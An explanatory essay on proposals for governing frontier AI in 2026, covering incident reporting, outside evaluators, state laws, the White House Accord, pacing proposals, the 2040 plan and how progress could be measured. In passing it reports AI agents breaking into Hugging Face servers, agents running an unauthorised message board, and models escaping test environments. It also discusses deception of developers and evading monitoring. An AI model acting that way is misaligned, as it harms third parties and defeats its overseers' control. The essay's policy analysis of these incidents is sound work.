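A few companies hold most of the evidence about automated AI research. Fist and colleagues want those companies to publish, among other things, how often people check the AI's work on each type of task and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Outsiders could then notice an acceleration early. Fist and colleagues would leave most of this to voluntary disclosure, with legal requirements only for information about managing risk, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. This approach protects trade secrets, but companies are least likely to volunteer the most worrying figures.

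Anthropic's framework would require a public risk report at least every six months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, so a report could be badly out of date before the next one is due. Anthropic accepts that the reports may need to be more frequent.

Developers would also have to hire an outside evaluator, who would see the full risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. But a company that picks its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that private evaluators can never replace a government's authority to act.

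The government's own reviews are also hard to scrutinize. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary federal review process for advanced models. In September, ARI (2026) sent President Trump a letter in which AI policy advocates asked the administration to publish the framework it was using.

### Expert staff and the power to act

Officials need people who can understand what the companies report. Fist and colleagues propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year. An earlier plan from their institute proposed 184 staff for that budget. CAISI could place some of them inside AI companies and could directly contact a senior official at the White House or in the cabinet. Without that access, a warning could wait within a department while the situation changed, much as the warnings at Knight Capital and OpenAI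 did.

In August, Fist and colleagues proposed that CAISI also write guidelines for very rapid AI progress, with thresholds that trigger a response, such as an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. By December, the White House and the AI companies were discussing real discoveries about the security of cryptography. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the government judged that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what finding would have led to a different response.

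Anthropic's framework sets out how an agency might stop a dangerous model. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

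Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse. The agency might have to go to court, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. It might also be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second rule would make political interference harder, but officials could then do nothing about a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

The US executive branch can use existing powers to restrict an AI model quickly, without waiting for Congress. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order came within days of Amodei's essay, but the timing doesn't show that the two were connected.

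OpenAI proposes "containment playbooks", plans that companies and governments would agree on beforehand for limiting the harm from a dangerous or uncontrolled system. Anthropic acknowledges that this field is immature and recommends work on detecting and shutting down AI systems that have escaped their developers' control.

### Resilience to cyber and biological attack

Rules for developers don't help much if an attacker uses a stolen model or one from a country without such rules. The second half of Anthropic's framework therefore covers ways to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Governments would have to start early, because stockpiles and warning systems take years to build.

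To defend against biological attacks, Anthropic recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who is placing it. It also wants surveillance that can detect unfamiliar diseases, and stocks of reusable respirators for essential workers. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they easily meet the Institute for Progress's third criterion.

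The proposals on cybersecurity address speed more directly. AI can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each within seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would have binding schedules for installing fixes, and small water utilities and hospitals would get engineers to help them. Seven days would be a big improvement, but in the PHP case attackers broke into test servers within five days of the fixes.

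Anthropic also asks for legal protection, including exemptions from antitrust law, so that AI companies can share information about threats. This could help them warn one another quickly, but it would also make some cooperation between competitors easier, so legislators would need to define the exemption narrowly.

### Support for workers and a share of the gains

OpenAI and Amodei both expect AI to displace workers faster than existing programmes can respond. OpenAI proposes unemployment support that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold, much like price bands in stock markets, which also take effect at preset limits. Congress would debate the threshold and the payments beforehand, so it wouldn't have to pass a new law during a crisis. However, unemployment figures arrive weeks late and can't show whether AI caused a job loss.

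Amodei's proposals include wage insurance and tax credits for employers who keep their staff, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference. If it covered half the gap, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would get $10,000. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job, so he also proposes longer-term income support.

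OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, a national investment fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It also proposes shifting taxes from wages towards capital, since a tax on wages raises less money as AI does more of the work. The paper does not settle the tax rates or who would pay into the fund. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

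The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations are about the risk from automated AI research, which could become serious while most people still have their jobs. None of them is about workers' incomes.

### Protection against concentrated power

A company with much better AI than everyone else, or a government that controlled such a company, might use that AI to escape the usual checks on power. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. They also want many different groups to have access to the most advanced AI.

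They also suggest deciding in advance how AI systems should respond to people who try to seize power. Suppose a system has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Its developers need to have decided how sure it must be before it refuses. Soldiers and civil servants have often made such decisions, at human speed. If AI did their work, a leader might need far fewer people to cooperate.

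OpenAI's list includes legal limits on how governments use AI. Amodei wants to ban autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, Coin Insider reports.

These aims can conflict with safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that putting all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners but would give whoever ran it enormous power. A regulator that can block models would also have power over AI development, though less of it. Anthropic would therefore require the regulator to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and would let developers challenge its decisions in court.

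### What is in force

The laws governments have passed are much narrower than these proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
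|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | A public safety framework, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework and registration with the state | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
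| EU rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Technical documentation; for the largest models, also risk assessment, safeguards and security | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | None |

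Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits don't begin until 2028, the year OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and Amodei wants the United States to have a similar power. Anthropic's framework would make US penalties rise with global revenue and repeated violations.

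Developers may also need less computing power in the future to train a dangerous model. Anthropic therefore suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do, not just on how much computing power was used to train it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

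The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording about break-ins to test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

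It had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies have now agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

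The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, which allows the lenient choices that Anthropic's framework tries to prevent.

Even so, the accord could bring in outside auditors about a year before Illinois does, which would be a real gain if they publish what they find.

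### Are 72 hours or 15 days soon enough?

Reporting a fast incident to a government within 72 hours will not stop it. In July, the main expansion of the intrusion into Hugging Face took under 13 hours, and Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Automatic limits and the company's own staff must stop such incidents, which is why OpenAI is aiming for internal alerts within 30 minutes.

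A legally required report is useful after an incident because other developers may have the same weakness and officials may need to warn possible victims. Whether the report is due in three days or 15 can matter. On 27 June, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised the alert that led staff to the agents' unauthorised message board. If that alert had started the clock, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after they got in. If the clock had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, the deadlines would have been 23 July and 4 August. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

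But Fist and colleagues conclude that neither deadline would have applied, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Anthropic's proposed definition might not have covered it either. That definition includes stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the July incident met those conditions.

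The definition of an incident therefore matters more than the number of hours. OpenAI's April list would include near-misses, where nobody was hurt, so companies would file more reports. Many would be trivial, and CAISI or another agency would need staff to sort them.

A very short deadline also produces incomplete reports, because investigators may not know within three days what went wrong. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers submit a brief initial report and add detail later. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That seems better than a single deadline for everything.

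### The case against new rules

Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and he has urged Congress to replace state AI laws with a federal one. Companies that operate nationally have a fair complaint that three state laws with different definitions and deadlines mean three sets of paperwork, and that laws in all fifty states would add much more.

The dispute is mostly about what would replace state AI laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is "rigorous". OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that OpenAI specifies how to override state law far more fully than how to measure risk or who would assess it. If Congress enacted the override before the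 rules for assessing risk, the state protections would disappear before anything replaced them.

Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that when leading AI companies help design the rules, compliance costs may keep out smaller competitors. The $500 million thresholds reduce this problem because start-ups don't have to comply, but companies that helped write the definitions still have an advantage.

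Each month that a regulator holds back a safe model may also delay benefits such as new medicines, a harm that is harder to see than an accident. Rules that bind only American developers could also help their Chinese competitors. Both concerns are good reasons to keep rules narrow, which Fist and colleagues' criteria are meant to do. Both are weaker as objections to incident reports or a better-staffed CAISI, which would hardly slow developers down.

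The strongest objection to early rules, which Amodei himself made, used to be that nobody knew what the dangers would look like. That objection is much weaker for cybersecurity and the containment of agents after several companies' models broke out of their test environments in one year. It still applies to superintelligence, where any detailed rule written today would be partly a guess.

### What the new Congress might do

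Democrats won the November elections by a wide margin and will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the result makes major action on AI more likely but still difficult. He wants much stricter rules, so his caution about their chances is worth taking seriously.

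Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. That seems possible, because several Republican senators already favour action, and four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Overriding a veto from Trump takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

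The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, shows what a compromise might look like. It would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) also provides for licensed outside assessors and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again.

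Wiblin sees several ways for Congress to make progress despite the threat of a veto. It could pass measures that both parties already support, such as better protection of model weights against Chinese theft. It could fund CAISI through the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto. Senators can question nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees can make company staff testify under oath about unpublished tests. Congress can hold hearings without passing a new law, so they could begin within weeks.

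Wiblin expects that stronger rules would require another incident at least as shocking as the one in July. Support could then grow very quickly, and legislators who had never worked on AI would have to choose among whatever proposals were ready. He therefore wants people to draft good bills now, while they have time to think. Fist and colleagues similarly fear that a frightened public would demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also stop people from using AI for medicine or for defence against the next attack.

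## Should AI development be slowed to leave more time?

There is a good case for starting now to build the means to slow AI development, since nobody could build them during an emergency. The case for using them immediately is weaker, because it depends on whether rivals would slow down too, whether anyone can measure the pace of development, and whether developers would spend the extra time on safety.

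### What employees of AI companies asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, so that safeguards can keep up. The signatories think companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because they believe competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text appears in thezvi's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

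The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They also don't say what the tools for a slowdown are, what should trigger them or how long a slowdown should last. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option to slow down later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

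On the first day, 1,134 people signed, nearly a quarter of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan. xAI was conspicuously missing. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees hadn't signed, but thezvi notes that the best-known researchers did so at a much higher rate.

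OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and said its own research showed the need for such tools.

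Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the statement is too soft. He objects that "emerging risks" could mean either models that escape from tests or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it because it lets people with very different fears sign. However, those signatories may want different things when somebody proposes a slowdown.

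On 3 September, the lawmakers behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

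Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace and proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to provide this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The four biggest AI companies all backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, added that the details needed work.

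### From keeping the option open to a ban

The July statement is the mildest proposal, because its signatories would develop ways to slow AI development without using them. The Institute for Progress would also agree on when to use them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds that show when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI research crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Companies could instead work on making further automation safer, or on bringing existing AI to more people. They might keep every chip running but use them for different experiments. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

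Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors without human involvement. But Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 under an international agreement, a plan it calls Plan A.

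The strongest proposal is to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published this proposal in October 2025 as the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

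The ban has no end date, so it could last forever if scientists never agreed. It also does not specify who would decide whether they had agreed. Developers could continue to improve AI below the level of superintelligence, but nobody knows exactly where that level begins. A company might reach it while trying to build a better programming assistant.

### How the 2040 plan would work

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tells the plan as a story set in the coming years. In the story, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030 if the United States and China hadn't made a deal the year before. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the stages:

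| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop developing new models for a time, while people continue to use existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI spreads through the economy but stays at the level of the best human experts |
| 2035–2039 | The cap stays while researchers learn to train honest AI systems and to verify that they are safe |
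| From 2040 | The consortium loosens the cap, and AI systems help to check their successors |

Neither country would have to trust the other. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains the checks:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can watch where each chip goes.
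2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could begin simpler checks immediately, by counting chips and installing cameras. A more advanced option is to verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted computer. If the chip answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

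A country with a million chips could hide 15,000 of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan ends in 2040. Another is that agreements collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous model may eventually need so few computers that inspectors would never find them.

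The estimate for secret projects is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about such projects and that much more analysis is possible.

The politics are more doubtful than the engineering. The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good choices, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens this part to a fairy tale. China's agreement is easier to imagine than it may seem, because China is behind and would gain from enforced parity, while the United States would give up its lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

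### What would anyone measure?

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count chips, but it is a poor measure of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in model capabilities. Training most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold for California's strictest rules.

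Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who obeyed a fixed limit on computing power could train a model in two years that would need 36 times the limit today. After about two years and four months, someone who had hidden 1.5% of a country's chips could do as much with them as all the country's chips can do now.

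The 2040 plan therefore has to slow algorithmic progress as well as control the chips. It includes measures for this, but it also calls for companies to publish their research. When AI Futures Project announced the plan on an online forum, one reader objected that publication would spread any very efficient new method to everyone. An author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant doubted that small groups could get far, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, controlling the chips also slows algorithmic progress. Kaplan's view is compatible with this, since he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

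Pachocki proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the pre-training loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until safeguards were ready.

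Kaplan objects that a model can become much more capable without any change in this number. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
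|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It might also have made developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the number is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

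Kaplan prefers a combination of tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI speeds up research. He also favors having outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

Tests of finished models are noisy, though. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, that range covers more than two years of progress. An inspector couldn't tell from such a result whether a company had obeyed a limit for the past year.

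A limit on the rate of AI progress would also need a scale of ability with equal steps, like a thermometer's. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points more than its predecessor on Anthropic's index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points more than 3.6, but that doesn't make the second improvement more than twice as large. The Institute for Progress's threshold approach would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would only have to establish whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

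### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. A superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so delaying it could mean that more people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading.

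The paper counts only the interests of people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a young adult, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let $p$ be the probability that it kills everyone instead. Building it raises life expectancy if

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any $p$ below 97%. This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If it only doubled the years people have left, the same sum would allow a risk of up to 50%.

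Delaying AI development may reduce the risk by giving safety research more time. Bostrom accounts for this and several other factors, including how much people value later years and a better quality of life. He finds that even high risks are often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the details. Each year of waiting costs the lives of those who die before the benefits arrive, so waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when

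$$\text{fall in risk over the year} > \text{share of people who die} \times (1-p)$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range of 10 to 30% for human extinction, and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting would then lower the risk by two percentage points. If 2.5% of people died each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years at a constant death rate, the expected loss from those deaths would also be two points, and there would be almost no reason to wait. But the world's death rate is about 0.8%, because much of the population is young. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile for roughly a decade, about as long as the 2040 plan would last. If safety research made no progress, waiting would not be worthwhile at all.

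People disagree about timing partly because they disagree about whose lives count. Those who also care about future generations would accept a much longer delay. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if all possible future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

A slowdown also wouldn't sacrifice all the benefits of AI. Under the 2040 plan, the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These are predictions within a scenario, not evidence that growth would be that fast. But AI at the level of the best human experts could speed up medicine, so people would lose less by waiting for better AI.

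### What if rivals don't slow down?

Two companies that fear an accident may each prefer that both slow down, but each does best commercially if only its rival slows down. If neither can check whether the other has slowed, both keep racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the July signatories describe much the same position. Investors add to the pressure. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI.

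The same problem exists between countries. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the most advanced AI might come from developers whom American regulators can't reach. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to chips, so that the United States has a large enough lead to use some of it for safety work. This makes a short slowdown less risky, but it also gives China a reason to suspect the motive for an agreement.

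Neither the US nor China welcomed the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have cooperated a little since then. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than putting inspectors in data centres, but the two countries would need something like it to prevent a false alarm from ending a larger deal.

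The companies did much to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they used it to argue for military contracts and against regulation, and says they may have misrepresented China's priorities. The rivalry may still be real, but because the companies have an interest in promoting it, officials should look for independent evidence of what Chinese developers are doing before accepting the race as a reason to reject any slowdown.

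### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all car makers agreed to delay better engines, their customers would have an obvious complaint. An agreement to delay better AI models looks similar.

In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds. They built their case from the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs allege harm to people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

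Expressing similar opinions, even on the same day, doesn't amount to an agreement. But the companies have also talked privately. Exame's *Trégua dos titãs* (2026) cites a report that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met regularly since July to discuss a joint body for safety standards. Such bodies are common in other industries, but the legal risk would be greater if the meetings also covered when to release models or how fast to improve them.

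Companies face less antitrust risk if each decides on its own to slow down, or if all obey a law that applies to everyone. The framework that the state lawmakers requested is riskier, because competitors would negotiate it among themselves, and a letter from state politicians doesn't protect them from federal law. A federal waiver could protect them. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

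### Who would control the brakes?

Whoever can slow AI development can also favour some developers over others. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, asked in September whether the companies' motives were purely altruistic. A slowdown could preserve the lead of companies already ahead, two of which were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Governments could misuse these powers too. Nolan says the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models last summer had few rules and little transparency. An official with the power to halt training could threaten a company that had offended the president. A strict limit might also require close surveillance. Alexander concedes that completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms could take measures that look authoritarian, and he gives this as another reason to make the plan temporary.

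The AI Futures Project replies that a race concentrates power more than a slowdown would. If one company won, a handful of people might control the world's only superintelligent systems. Under the 2040 plan, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and Kokotajlo wants developers to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. The plan might prevent one company from dominating, but the two governments that run the inspections would still have enormous influence. Published rules and the right to challenge decisions in court would reduce this danger within those two countries, but would do less to protect a small country that depended on both governments for its chips.

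### Would developers use the extra time for safety?

The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023. Amodei thinks that made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models couldn't yet act as agents or deceive people much, so he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have many of the faults that worry researchers, and he thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend that time on running the company's operations more carefully and on alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. His argument also supports Bostrom's idea of a pause late in development, when researchers can study the system itself.

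Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that in one week of July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety work. If it kept that share, a one-year delay would add as much computing power for safety as doubling the share to 12% for a year without a delay. At 30%, a single year would provide as much as five years at 6%. Safety research needs more than computing power, and a single week may not be typical. But the comparison suggests that how developers use their resources matters at least as much as how long a slowdown lasts.

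Anthropic also sped up while its chief executive was calling for restraint. Amodei published the September essay while METR was conducting the review that found Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended Anthropic's decision to remove the details of what caused the acceleration, because they might help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the details leaves outsiders less able to judge whether the company is slowing down. The finding also complicates the lawsuit over the alleged agreement, since at least one of the accused companies had been accelerating.

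thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a deeper conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also gives them a reason to race. It could resolve part of the conflict by promising to stop at particular points whatever its rivals did. OpenAI showed that a company can stop for a while when it paused some of its own training after the July incident.

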